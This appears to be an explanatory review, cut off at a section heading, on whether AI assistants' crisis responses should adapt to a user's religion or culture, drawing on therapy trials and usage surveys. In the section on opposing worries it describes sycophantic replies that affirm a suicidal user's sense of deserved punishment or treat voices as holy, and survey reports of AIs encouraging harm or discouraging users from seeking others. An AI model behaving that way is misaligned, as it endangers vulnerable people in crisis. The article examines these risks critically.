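# Should AI crisis responses adapt to a user's worldview?

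## What does it mean to adapt a crisis response to a worldview?

People in distress use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for mental health support, although their developers did not build them for this. Some of these people are suicidal, are hurting themselves or have lost touch with reality. Some also mention their beliefs or the community they come from. It is an open question whether, and how much, the assistant's answer should then change. Psychotherapists faced this question long before AI assistants existed, and some have tested treatments that draw on a patient's religion or culture.

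Suppose two people each write to an AI assistant, "I can't keep doing this. Everyone would be better off without me." One of them adds, "I pray every night and God has gone quiet." Both messages express a sense of being a burden, which *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists among the implicit signals of suicidal thinking. Neither person has mentioned suicide outright, so the assistant has to ask both whether they are considering it. For the person who prays, adapting the response might also mean asking about her prayers or suggesting that she talk to a priest or an imam. But she has not said which religion she belongs to, whether she wants to talk about it, or whether the people she worships with comfort her or add to her distress.

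*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "mental health crisis" to mean a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or trouble functioning. A crisis response is what an assistant says and does when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, for instance through delusions) or other acute danger. A worldview is a person's religious, spiritual, cultural or secular beliefs about what is true, what matters and why people suffer. Adaptation means changing the wording, examples, referrals or content of a response to fit that worldview. An assistant that becomes more urgent when a user talks of acting on suicidal thoughts tonight is adjusting to risk, not worldview, and should do so for anyone.

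### Four things that can change

The smallest change is in wording and tone. An assistant can repeat the person's phrase about God going quiet and ask about it, rather than translate it into "feeling unsupported" as a stock reply would. This has little downside, though a program that wrote as if it prayed too would be deceiving someone vulnerable. Users seem to care about honesty of this kind. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support how much seven qualities of a reply mattered to them. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked highest and emotional warmth lowest, though warmth still averaged about 4 on a five-point scale.

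A reply can also draw its examples and sources of hope from the person's own beliefs. Depending on the person, the reason to get through the night might be a psalm, a daughter or an unfinished piece of work. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) introduces a test of how models answer everyday ethical questions, and reports that they often leave religion out where human raters thought it relevant. It suggests that models mention religious resources as one possible path, or ask whether the user would like guidance from that perspective. Its examples are matters like grief and forgiving a spouse. The advice may need to be adapted for a suicidal user, because a passage about suffering that steadies one believer can make another feel condemned.

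Referrals send the person to someone outside the conversation, such as clergy, a community-run helpline or a secular counselling service. They already vary by country. Anthropic, which makes Claude, shows users at risk a banner that draws on a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries. Varying referrals by belief is more contentious. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) model assistants on community helpers, who are teachers, religious leaders or peers trained to recognise a crisis and connect the person to support. They want assistants to work with the user to find routes to help that are feasible and culturally familiar.

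There is a little evidence that the choice of referral matters. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The causation could run the other way, since people who have a trusted friend may mention that friend and so prompt the suggestion. The survey also doesn't show what happens when an AI suggests a familiar contact instead of professional support, for example by giving an imam's number in place of a crisis line rather than alongside it.

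The remaining level is the safety steps themselves: asking directly about suicide, judging how immediate the danger is, helping to make the person's surroundings safer and urging emergency care. Saltz and Leibowicz describe one routine, Question, Persuade, Refer, which trains ordinary people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and put them in touch with it. Another common step is writing a short safety plan with the person that lists warning signs, coping steps, contacts and ways to make their surroundings safer. Adapting at this level would mean, for example, skipping the question about suicide because the user's religion forbids it, or not advising the user to go to hospital because they trust only in prayer. Although Kaveladze and colleagues are interested in familiar routes, they want assistants to recommend emergency care when it is appropriate, even if the user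 pushes back.

The dispute is mostly about how far down this list adaptation should go. Few people would mind an assistant using a user's own words, but most would object if it skipped the question about suicide because of a user's belief. Reasonable people disagree about whether it should adapt the hope it offers and the referrals it makes. The layers also overlap somewhat, since an assistant can ask everybody about suicide and still phrase the question more gently for someone who finds the word shameful. So when people speak of fixed elements, the parts of a crisis response that stay the same for every user, they can mean that a step always happens even if its wording varies.

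### How the assistant comes to know

In the simplest case, the user states their worldview. People bring up religion with AI systems unprompted. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes a Buddhist who had no teacher nearby and turned to an assistant for help interpreting the Heart Sutra, and it reports more than 20 similar discussions. A stated belief is the best evidence of a worldview that an assistant is likely to get, but it is limited. Someone who says "I'm Muslim" may pray five times a day, or may have parents who do but not pray themselves. A follow-up question resolves most of this uncertainty.

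Some assistants store facts from earlier chats, so they may have information about a user's worldview before a conversation starts. A request for Ramadan recipes in spring could shape the reply to a crisis in autumn. By then the user may have left the faith, or may not expect the assistant to bring it up. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude through accounts posing as teenagers with memory both on and off, which seems the right precaution.

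The information can also come from an operator, meaning a business or group that builds a product on a developer's model and gives the model standing instructions. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many products run on the large developers' models in this way. A church could offer a support app whose instructions tell the model that its users are Christians. That would be true of most users, but it might be false of a teenager who is writing because she has stopped believing and cannot tell her parents.

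Finally, the model may guess a user's worldview from a name, a greeting, a dialect or a location. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a South African counselling model with such a guess built into its training data. Because most people in the census identify as Christian, its developers reasoned that a client is "probably Christian". They had a language model decide whether scripture would improve the counsellor's reply in each training dialogue. Where the answer was yes, they inserted verses at random, with a probability of about 0.7. Neither step required the client to have mentioned a faith. Even an accurate census figure can't establish what an individual user believes, and the assumption would be wrong for users in the non-Christian minority.

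Assistants already act on guesses about other traits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company moves a user into a more protected version of ChatGPT if the user states an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that the user is under 18. Treating stated and estimated ages alike is defensible because an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets some extra safeguards. Religion has no equivalent, since no faith is safer to assume than another.

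### How many people this concerns

The most widely cited estimates, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), are that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy, often with grandiose ideas and little sleep). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new rates. If the old rates still held, the counts would be at least 1.35 million and 630,000.

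These numbers are rough, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improve. The cases are hard to measure because they are rare. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches all 700 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users will raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than the number of real cases. The company's categories also overlap, so their figures should not be added together.

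Surveys measure the much larger group of people who use AI for any kind of mental health support, but their results vary with whom they asked and what they asked about. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 16% of American adults, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29, had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Those figures include people who only looked up symptoms. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) asked about emotional support and found that one in ten adults used chatbots for it. The share was one in five among adults under 30, according to its companion page, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The shares are higher among people who already use generative AI. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026), on the medical news site Healio, reports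 research in which nearly a third of these users, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, used it for mental health support.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. KFF found higher use among Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) than among White adults (12%), and 30% among the uninsured. Race is not a worldview, but a stock reply written for one kind of user will reach many other kinds. These surveys don't report how many people in crisis mention a faith or a community, which is the figure that would matter most here.

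### Two opposing worries

One worry is that a uniform script drives people away. Kaveladze and colleagues give the case of a teenager who opens up for the first time, receives a templated helpline number and takes it as a dismissal. Chatbots' first replies are already much alike. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In 99.7% of them, the first reply to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts recommended outside help. When the simulated user declined and the chatbot urged help again, it asked what stood in the way only 2% of the time, so someone with a religious reason for refusing would seldom have been asked for it. The opposite worry is that a reply adapted to a person's beliefs may endanger them, for example by agreeing that their suffering is a deserved punishment or that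 the voices they hear are holy. Developers call the tendency to agree in this way sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or would really help them.

The two worries, that a script will put people off and that a compliant AI will harm them, seem to apply most to the same people. Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank six possible replies to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and scored how far each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued, tailored conversation. The average preference was +1.30 among those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07, close to indifference, among those with two or more markers of risk. Of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44.1% said an AI had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from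 talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts. This measure combines three behaviours and relies on memory, and an ungrounded belief need not be a religious one.

### What a trial can settle

Comparing users who received an adapted reply with users who did not would be a poor way to decide between these worries, because people who mention their faith may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having a congregation that looks in on them. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways researchers cannot measure, so a sizeable difference at the end is probably due to the treatment.

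Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size, written *d* or, with a small correction for sample size, *g*. It is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Dividing this way lets readers compare trials that used different questionnaires. By convention, an effect of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, for example, participants averaged 11.8 on a six-question distress scale from 0 to 24, where 13 or more marks serious distress, and the standard deviation was 5.4. If a trial among such people found an effect of 0.5 in favour of adapted replies, the adapted group would finish 2.7 points lower on average than the other group.

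Effect sizes from studies other than trials need more careful interpretation. In the same survey, people with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful AI behaviour than people without, with *d* = 0.57 and a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.29 to 0.86. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the first group would have reported more such behaviour than about 72% of the second. But the groups were not randomly assigned, so the effect size can't show whether the AI made some people worse or whether conversations went wrong more easily for people who were already worse.

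Trials of religiously and culturally adapted therapy report their results in these units, and randomisation removes that ambiguity. But the results are still averages, so a treatment can lower average distress by half a standard deviation while a few people get worse. A trial of ordinary size is also unlikely to detect a change in something as rare as suicide.

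## Does therapy adapted to a patient's religion or culture work better?

Patients who receive therapy adapted to their religion or culture usually finish a trial somewhat less distressed than the comparison group. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the adaptation. Some trials compare adapted therapy with a waiting list, others with a different therapy, and a few with the same therapy minus its religious or cultural content. The advantage tends to be smaller in trials where the two treatments are more alike.

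### What therapists change

Most adapted treatments start from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps the patient notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious. Behavioural activation is a related but simpler treatment for depression. Depressed people tend to withdraw from activities they used to find rewarding, so the therapist asks what the patient values and helps them plan activities that fit. *Treating depression in Muslim communities* (Mir, West and colleagues, 2026) pooled three trials of BA-M, a version for Muslims, in Turkey, Pakistan and the UK.

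A course of BA-M takes 6 to 12 sessions. The therapist first assesses the patient's values to find out how much religion matters to them. Patients who say it is important can choose to use a self-help booklet that draws on Islamic teachings to support the therapy's usual goals. The booklet also encourages "positive religious coping", which means holding one's faith in a way that gives meaning, hope and self-esteem. One patient who has stopped going out might plan to return to Friday prayers, while another might plan a weekly walk with a friend. Therapists said BA-M also let them challenge interpretations of religious teaching that contributed to a patient's depression, such as the feeling of being punished.

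Although everyone in these trials identified as Muslim, therapists still needed to assess each patient's values. Two UK patients dropped out because their therapists had assumed their religious values instead of asking. *Addressing therapist concerns about religion in cognitive behavioural therapy* (Hassan, Wakelin and Thew, 2026) advises therapists to raise religion routinely, including with patients whose notes or appearance don't suggest they are religious. It suggests asking whether religion is an important part of the person's life. "Do you follow a particular religion?" works less well, because someone who has left a faith can truthfully say no even if that faith shaped their whole upbringing.

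Other researchers have adapted CBT itself. Koenig, Pearce and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 132 people with major depression and a chronic physical illness to religious or conventional CBT (*Religious vs. conventional cognitive behavioral therapy for major depression*). Both groups had ten 50-minute sessions over 12 weeks, nearly all by telephone. The team developed Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu versions of the religious treatment (Koenig, 2012, *Religious versus Conventional Psychotherapy for Major Depression*).

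De Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida (2021), in *Religion-Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, reviewed the manuals and trial reports of ten religion-adapted treatments to see what therapists did. In one example, the therapist tells Christian patients that the Greek word behind "repent" in the Bible, *metanoia*, literally means to change how you think. The patient learns the same skill that ordinary CBT teaches, but with a reason from their own tradition. Some treatments include prayer, worship or charity work as scheduled activities. In others, the patient pictures a distressing scene while imagining how their faith would help them cope with it. Seven of the ten protocols included explicit instructions to respect patients' beliefs and not try to convert anyone.

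### How large the benefit is

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average effect. *Integrating clients' religion and spirituality within psychotherapy* (2018) is a large one on religious adaptation, with 97 studies and 7,181 participants. Hook, Captari and colleagues (2019), in *Religion and Spirituality*, report its results in a later book chapter, and they depend heavily on what the other group received:

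| Comparison group | Effect on psychological outcomes (*g*) | Effect on spiritual outcomes (*g*) | Chance that a random adapted patient does better psychologically |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.74 | 0.74 | 70% |
| A secular therapy | 0.33 | 0.43 | 59% |
| The same therapy without the religious content | 0.13 | 0.34 | 54% |

The percentages in the last column come from a short calculation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the adapted group does better than a randomly chosen patient from the other group is

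chance = Φ(*g* / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For *g* = 0.13, dividing by 1.41 gives 0.09, and about 54% of the curve lies below that point. If adaptation made no difference at all, the chance would be 50%.

The bottom row of the table comes from additive trials, in which both groups get the same treatment and only one also gets religious content. Hook and colleagues call these the more rigorous studies and conclude that the two treatments relieved distress equally well. The treatment with religious content improved spiritual well-being more. That improvement doesn't necessarily make someone less depressed, but many religious patients would value it in its own right, and it might be a reason to offer adapted therapy even if it relieved no extra distress.

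Another meta-analysis, *The evaluation of religious and spirituality-based therapy compared to standard treatment* (2023), is more favourable. It covers 23 randomised trials in patients with a diagnosis and reports an advantage over regular treatment of *g* = 0.52 for symptoms and daily functioning combined. This means that a patient given the religious or spiritual therapy has about a 64% chance of doing better than one given regular treatment. For symptoms alone, the advantage was 0.44 at the end of treatment and 0.72 at a later follow-up. The benefit may have grown after treatment, perhaps because patients kept up religious practices, or the trials with a follow-up may have had better results to begin with.

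The results of the BA-M trials fall between these estimates. Mir and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale that runs from 0 to 27. Among 266 patients, those who received BA-M scored 2.72 points lower at the end than those who received the usual treatment, after adjustment for starting scores (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 3.93). Final scores had a standard deviation of about 7.15, so the difference is roughly 0.38 standard deviations, close to Hook and colleagues' figure for comparisons with secular therapy.

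Mir and colleagues also counted the patients whose scores fell by at least five points, a change large enough to matter to the person. About 70% of BA-M patients improved by that much, compared with about 58% of patients in the usual treatment. BA-M patients made up 60.1% of the 173 patients who improved by that much and 56% of the whole sample.

### Why the figures differ

The choice of comparison explains a lot of the spread in results. Patients on a waiting list have no therapist, no weekly appointment and no reason to expect improvement, so a trial that compares religious therapy with a waiting list measures the effect of all three as well as the religious content. Comparing it with another therapy is fairer, but the two treatments may still differ in several other ways.

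BA-M's comparison group, for example, mostly received CBT, and in the UK some received an open-ended social intervention from voluntary organisations, so the technique changed along with the religious content. This may not matter much, since Mir and colleagues cite evidence that behavioural activation and CBT work about equally well in general. But training and supervision also differed. Voluntary-sector staff who delivered BA-M in the UK had a five-day course in behavioural activation and monthly supervision. The researchers checked whether BA-M therapists followed the protocol but lacked the resources to do the same for the usual treatment. An additive trial would have given one group ordinary behavioural activation and the other BA-M, from equally well-trained therapists. Nobody has yet pooled such trials for Muslims.

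Attendance complicates the result further. BA-M patients attended 30% more sessions overall. In the UK, 51.7% of comparison patients attended only once, compared with 13.6% in BA-M. The main outcome was the score at each patient's last attended session, so for those who came only once, the "final" score dates from the start of treatment. The trial was therefore partly comparing people who had therapy with people who had hardly any. The religious content may have kept patients coming. Patients said in interviews that it did, and described BA-M as more authentic than the help they had had before. If so, this is a real benefit, perhaps the most important one, but it would mean that BA-M worked by keeping people in treatment, and its sessions need not have been more effective than others.

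The researchers also could not hide from patients which treatment they were getting, as a drug trial can with a placebo. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 themselves, and someone pleased to have their faith taken seriously may report feeling better partly for that reason. Every trial of talking therapy has this weakness, but it probably matters more when the treatment appeals to something as personal as religion.

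Researchers may also favour treatments that they invented. *Faith-adapted psychological therapies for depression and anxiety* (Anderson, Heywood-Everett and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 16 randomised trials of faith-adapted CBT. In 15 of them, the trial's researchers had devised the adapted treatment, and in eight, the lead researcher also delivered therapy. Someone who has spent years on a treatment may well unintentionally deliver it with more conviction than the alternative. None of the 16 reports described how the researchers stopped staff from knowing which group the next patient would join.

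The same review shows how much one trial can matter when there are so few. In five trials comparing Christian CBT with standard CBT for depression, the Christian version did better by an average of 0.31, with a confidence interval from 0.17 in favour of standard CBT to 0.80 in favour of Christian CBT. When Anderson and colleagues applied their rule for outliers and dropped one trial, by Johnson and colleagues (1994), the average rose to 0.59 and became statistically significant. But among the trials that used human therapists, the dropped trial was the only one whose report made clear that the lead researcher had delivered no therapy. It may have been an outlier for other reasons, but losing it makes the higher average harder to trust, because lead researchers' involvement in delivering therapy is already a problem in this literature.

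Effect sizes can also make a trivial difference look substantial. In all seven depression trials that compared faith-adapted with standard CBT, both groups ended on average with minimal symptoms. When nearly everyone scores close to the bottom of a scale, the standard deviation is small. If the standard deviation is 3 points, dividing a gap of 1.8 points by it gives an effect size of 0.6, even though a patient would hardly notice 1.8 points on a 63-point questionnaire. Anderson and colleagues thought the effects they found probably overstated the benefit of faith-adapted treatment.

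Koenig and colleagues' trial avoids some of these difficulties, because both groups had CBT for the same number of sessions of the same length. The researchers found no significant difference in depression at 12 weeks (*p* = 0.86). They also reported, in an article for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, that the two treatments were equally effective three months later. But the trial was small. The estimated difference was 0.33 points with a standard error of 1.80, so the data are compatible with an advantage of three or four points for either treatment. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of equivalence than the *p*-value might suggest, although its result agrees with the small average effect in the additive trials.

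These trials also recruited selectively. Koenig's team enrolled only patients who were at least somewhat religious or spiritual, as Pearce, Koenig and colleagues (2016) note in *Effects of Religious Versus Conventional Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy on Gratitude in Major Depression*. This limits the result to similar patients, though it doesn't by itself bias the comparison, because treatment was still assigned at random. The selection could also add to the blinding problem, because devout patients who hoped for the religious version may be disappointed to get the standard one, which would make the religious version look better.

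Very little of this evidence comes from computer-delivered therapy. Anderson and colleagues' review includes two such trials, both more than a decade older than today's AI assistants. In one, 46% of participants dropped out of standard computerised CBT, compared with 13% for the spiritual version. In the other, which tested a Jewish programme, 66% dropped out, at similar rates in both groups. Adaptation may help keep people in a programme, but two trials with conflicting results can't establish that.

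### Adapting to culture

Cultural adaptation changes an established treatment to fit a group's language, customs and understanding of illness. It may or may not include religion. In *No implementation without cultural adaptation*, Perera, Salamanca-Sanabria and colleagues (2020) describe a widely used checklist with eight items: language, persons, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. They applied it to a short World Health Organization programme for distressed people, which the Colombian Red Cross was using with Venezuelan migrants and displaced Colombians. The changes they considered included local sayings for distress, simpler words for "confidentiality", suitable ways to bring up thoughts of suicide, and childcare for people who could not otherwise attend.

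They had planned to hold group discussions with the migrants and displaced people, but had to cancel them for security reasons. Instead, they consulted four Red Cross staff and volunteers, then asked one Colombian and one Venezuelan psychologist to review the result. This was reasonable in the circumstances, but it shows that a therapy can be called "culturally adapted" because a handful of professionals thought carefully about a group. The label is therefore weak evidence of how well the therapy fits any one member of that group.

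As with religious adaptation, the comparison group affects how large the benefit looks. Two meta-analyses, of 76 and 65 studies, found benefits of *d* = 0.45 and 0.46 for adapted treatments. Perera and colleagues cite these figures as comparisons with unadapted treatments, but *A two-way street* (Cabassa and Baumann, 2013) lists the comparison groups as a mixture that included waiting lists and usual care. Benish and colleagues (2011) analysed only trials that directly compared adapted with unadapted therapy, and found an advantage of *d* = 0.32, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.43. That gives a patient in the adapted group about a 59% chance of doing better than one in the unadapted group. This modest benefit is more convincing than the larger figures because both groups received real therapy.

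Benish and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the more successful adaptations. The one that stood out was adapting treatment to the patient's explanatory model, meaning the person's own account of what is wrong, what caused it and what would help. Suppose a widow believes her exhaustion and chest pains come from grief she has had no proper chance to express. A therapist could translate a standard leaflet on depression into her language and still give her an explanation she finds irrelevant. If the therapist starts from the grief and presents each exercise as a way of mourning, she has more reason to try it. Another meta-analysis in Cabassa and Baumann's summary found larger benefits where therapists had matched the treatment's goals to the client's, or used metaphors that fitted the client's worldview.

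This is an attractive explanation of why adaptation might work, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers compared trials that had adapted the explanatory model with trials that had not, and did not randomly assign patients to have their explanatory model matched. The trials could therefore differ in other ways, such as how skilled or committed the therapists were. If the explanation is right, a therapist could get much of the benefit by asking patients what they think is causing their trouble, without knowing their religion or ethnicity beforehand.

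A later meta-analysis led by Nagayama Hall (2016) pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of them not of European American background. Adapted treatments had a medium-sized advantage over unadapted versions of the same treatments, a larger advantage than Benish and colleagues found. In the studies that reported remission, meaning that a patient no longer had the disorder, the odds of remission with adapted treatment were 9.80 times as high as with no treatment and about 3.4 times as high as with another active treatment. If 20% of the comparison patients recovered, an odds ratio of 9.80 would mean that 71% of the adapted group did. An odds ratio of 3.47, the figure for comparisons with a treatment that followed a manual, would mean 46%. Even that benefit is large enough to raise the suspicion that trials that were small or run by enthusiasts contributed a good deal to it.

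More recent work is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety (*g* = 0.86) and physical symptoms of distress (*g* = 0.89). The average effect on depression favoured adapted CBT (*g* = 0.59), but the confidence interval narrowly included zero, and the estimate fell to 0.34 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Effects on post-traumatic stress and quality of life were not significant either. The paper's discussion nonetheless lists depression among the outcomes with the strongest and most consistent effects, which its results don't support.

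The trials' results also varied widely. About 96% of the variation in the anxiety results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance. Wakif and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.22 around their average of 0.86. If that estimate is accurate and the effects follow a bell curve, the adapted therapy would have done worse than the comparison condition in roughly a quarter of settings. A few extreme trials may have inflated the spread, but an average of such varied results is a poor guide to how well any particular adaptation will work.

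Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care or a waiting list, so they tested whether adapted CBT works but couldn't show whether the adaptation improved it. Wakif and colleagues also excluded apps, web-based programmes and other digital formats, so their averages aren't direct evidence about an AI assistant.

### A gap in recovery

One argument for adaptation is that Muslim patients have recovered less often than others in ordinary services. In *Psychological Therapy Outcomes and Engagement in People of Different Religions* (2025), Shafan-Azhar, Suh and colleagues followed 70,098 patients who had therapy for anxiety or depression at five National Health Service services in London. They counted patients as reliably recovered if their symptoms fell by more than measurement error could explain and ended below the level that suggests a disorder. By this standard, 31.7% of Muslim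 patients recovered, compared with about 47% of Christians, of people with no religion and of people with other religions.

Some of this gap has little to do with the content of therapy. The Muslim patients were more depressed and anxious at the start, waited longer for treatment and were more likely to live in deprived areas. After adjusting for these and other differences, Shafan-Azhar and colleagues estimated the chance of recovery at 39.4% for Muslims and between 44.0% and 46.3% for the other groups. The adjustment removed more than half of the gap, leaving a difference of roughly five to seven percentage points.

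Christians did no worse than people with no religion, and patients in the "other religion" group, including Hindus, Sikhs, Jews and Buddhists, recovered about as often as the non-religious. The cause therefore seems more specific to Muslims in these services than a general mismatch between secular therapy and religious people. It might be a poor fit between the therapy and Muslims' beliefs, discrimination, or hardship that the statistics measured only roughly. Therapy adapted for Muslims would help with the poor fit and perhaps a little with discrimination.

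Muslims of White or other ethnic backgrounds had worse outcomes than Asian, Black or mixed-race Muslims. A service that adapted its therapy for South Asian patients, assuming this would reach most Muslims, would miss some of those with the worst outcomes. Shafan-Azhar and colleagues recommend that services consider cultural adaptations. Their study gives a good reason to try them, but it can't show that adaptations would work because it compared groups of patients, not treatments.

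### Who benefits most

Adaptation probably helps more when the patient is more religious, though the evidence is thin. Koenig and colleagues found no overall difference between religious and conventional CBT, but religious CBT did slightly better among the more religious patients, a result that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Adherence in this group was also somewhat higher with religious CBT (85.7% against 65.9%), but the group was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

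A trial by Razali and colleagues (2002) in Muslim patients with anxiety is more informative because it included people who were not religious. Anderson and colleagues report that the adapted therapy helped the religious patients significantly and the non-religious ones not at all, and that it showed no benefit across the whole group. An adaptation aimed at everyone labelled Muslim would therefore have looked useless on average, even though it helped the religious patients.

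In an experiment by Hassan and colleagues, British Muslims watched videos of a therapist who either explicitly acknowledged religion or offered to attend to the patient's values in general. They found CBT more credible, and expected more improvement from it, when the therapist mentioned religion. The experiment measured expectations, not outcomes, but expectations may affect whether someone comes back for a second session, which is when the UK comparison group in the BA-M trials lost most of its patients.

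Whether the therapist is religious seems to matter less, which is relevant to AI assistants because they have no faith to share. Propst and colleagues (1992) compared religious CBT, standard CBT, pastoral counselling and a waiting list among 66 depressed Christians. Both kinds of CBT were tested with religious and non-religious therapists. According to de Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida, religious CBT worked better when non-religious therapists delivered it. This is surprising, but one or two unusually good therapists could have produced the result, since there were only eight therapists and each combination of therapist type and treatment can have had only around ten patients.

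Hassan and colleagues conclude from this and later studies that a therapist's own religiosity did not affect the results of adapted therapy. But therapists in the Pakistani trial of BA-M, who were all Muslim like their patients, felt that the shared background had helped patients engage. Both could be true if a shared faith helps a therapist win trust at first but matters less once the therapist has shown real interest. Hassan and colleagues add that a therapist of the same religion can be at a disadvantage, because they may assume they already know what the religion means to the patient and not ask.

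## Does adaptation help people who are suicidal?

Most trials of adapted therapy enrolled people because they were depressed or anxious, not because they were suicidal. Fewer studies tested adapted help for people who had recently harmed themselves or thought about suicide. The best of these suggest that adapted therapy relieves suicidal thoughts sooner than ordinary care. None of them compared it with an unadapted version of the same therapy, and no published trial appears to have adapted a single crisis conversation to a person's beliefs.

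### Therapy after self-harm in Pakistan

Two large trials in Pakistan come closest to crisis care. The first, *A culturally adapted manual-assisted problem-solving intervention (CMAP) for adults* (Husain, Kiran and colleagues, 2023), tested a short form of CBT focused on solving problems. It enrolled 901 people who had come to hospitals and primary care centres in five cities after harming themselves. About 62% reported a serious or extreme intent to die. The CMAP group had six one-to-one sessions of about 50 minutes over three months. They went over what had led to the self-harm, made a crisis plan, practised solving problems and learned ways to handle negative thoughts. The last session was with the family.

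CMAP began as a self-help guide in English. Mental health professionals translated it into Urdu, then met with doctors and nurses to discuss which phrases and concepts to change. They added case examples that fitted Pakistani life and took account of gender roles and money troubles. They also replaced material on substance misuse with more on family conflict, which suited the patients, 78% of whom said a problem with another person had set off the episode. Husain and colleagues describe no religious changes, so the trial tested a therapy adapted to life in Pakistan rather than to each patient's beliefs.

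*Effectiveness of YCMAP (youth culturally adapted manual assisted problem solving) intervention* (Husain, Tofique and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which tested YCMAP, a version for adolescents. The trial enrolled 684 people aged 12 to 18 who had harmed themselves in the past three months. Therapists offered up to ten sessions and used stories about four fictional characters to help the adolescents talk about their own experiences. In both trials, researchers randomly assigned about half the patients to therapy plus "enhanced" usual care and the rest to enhanced usual care alone. The table's scores for suicidal thoughts are from a questionnaire scored from 0 to 38.

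| Outcome | Adults: CMAP | Adults: comparison | Adolescents: YCMAP | Adolescents: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated self-harm within 12 months | 17 of 433 (3.9%) | 23 of 452 (5.1%) | 3 of 334 (0.9%) | 15 of 340 (4.4%) |
| Suicidal thoughts at the start | 10.5 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Suicidal thoughts at 3 months | 1.9 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Suicidal thoughts at 12 months | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

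Among the adults, the difference in repeated self-harm could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.50, so the therapy might have more than halved the odds or raised them by half. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 27.7% without the therapy and 16.1% with it, based on a trial in Philadelphia. They calculated afterwards that they would have needed 9,368 patients to reliably detect a difference this small.

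CMAP relieved suicidal thoughts faster. At three months, the adjusted difference between the groups was 3.6 points, or roughly 0.55 standard deviations. By 12 months it had shrunk to 1.0 point and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the comparison group had caught up. Having fewer suicidal thoughts for several months is still a real benefit, and people may also be safer during that time.

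The adolescent result looks more impressive. If the figures are right, one fewer adolescent repeated self-harm for every 28 or so who received YCMAP. But the finding rests on only 18 cases of repeated self-harm, including one death by suicide in the YCMAP group. The researchers also lost touch with eight adolescents in that group and two in the comparison group. If all ten had harmed themselves again, which is a deliberately harsh assumption, the counts would be 11 of 342 in the YCMAP group and 17 of 342 in the comparison group, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

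Earlier research is another reason for caution. Husain and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which treatments for adolescents who self-harm were no better than control conditions at preventing another episode within a year (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.31). YCMAP's odds ratio was far lower, at 0.20, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller benefit. Some adolescents may also have hidden further self-harm, because attempted suicide was still a crime in Pakistan for most of the trial.

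### What the comparison groups received

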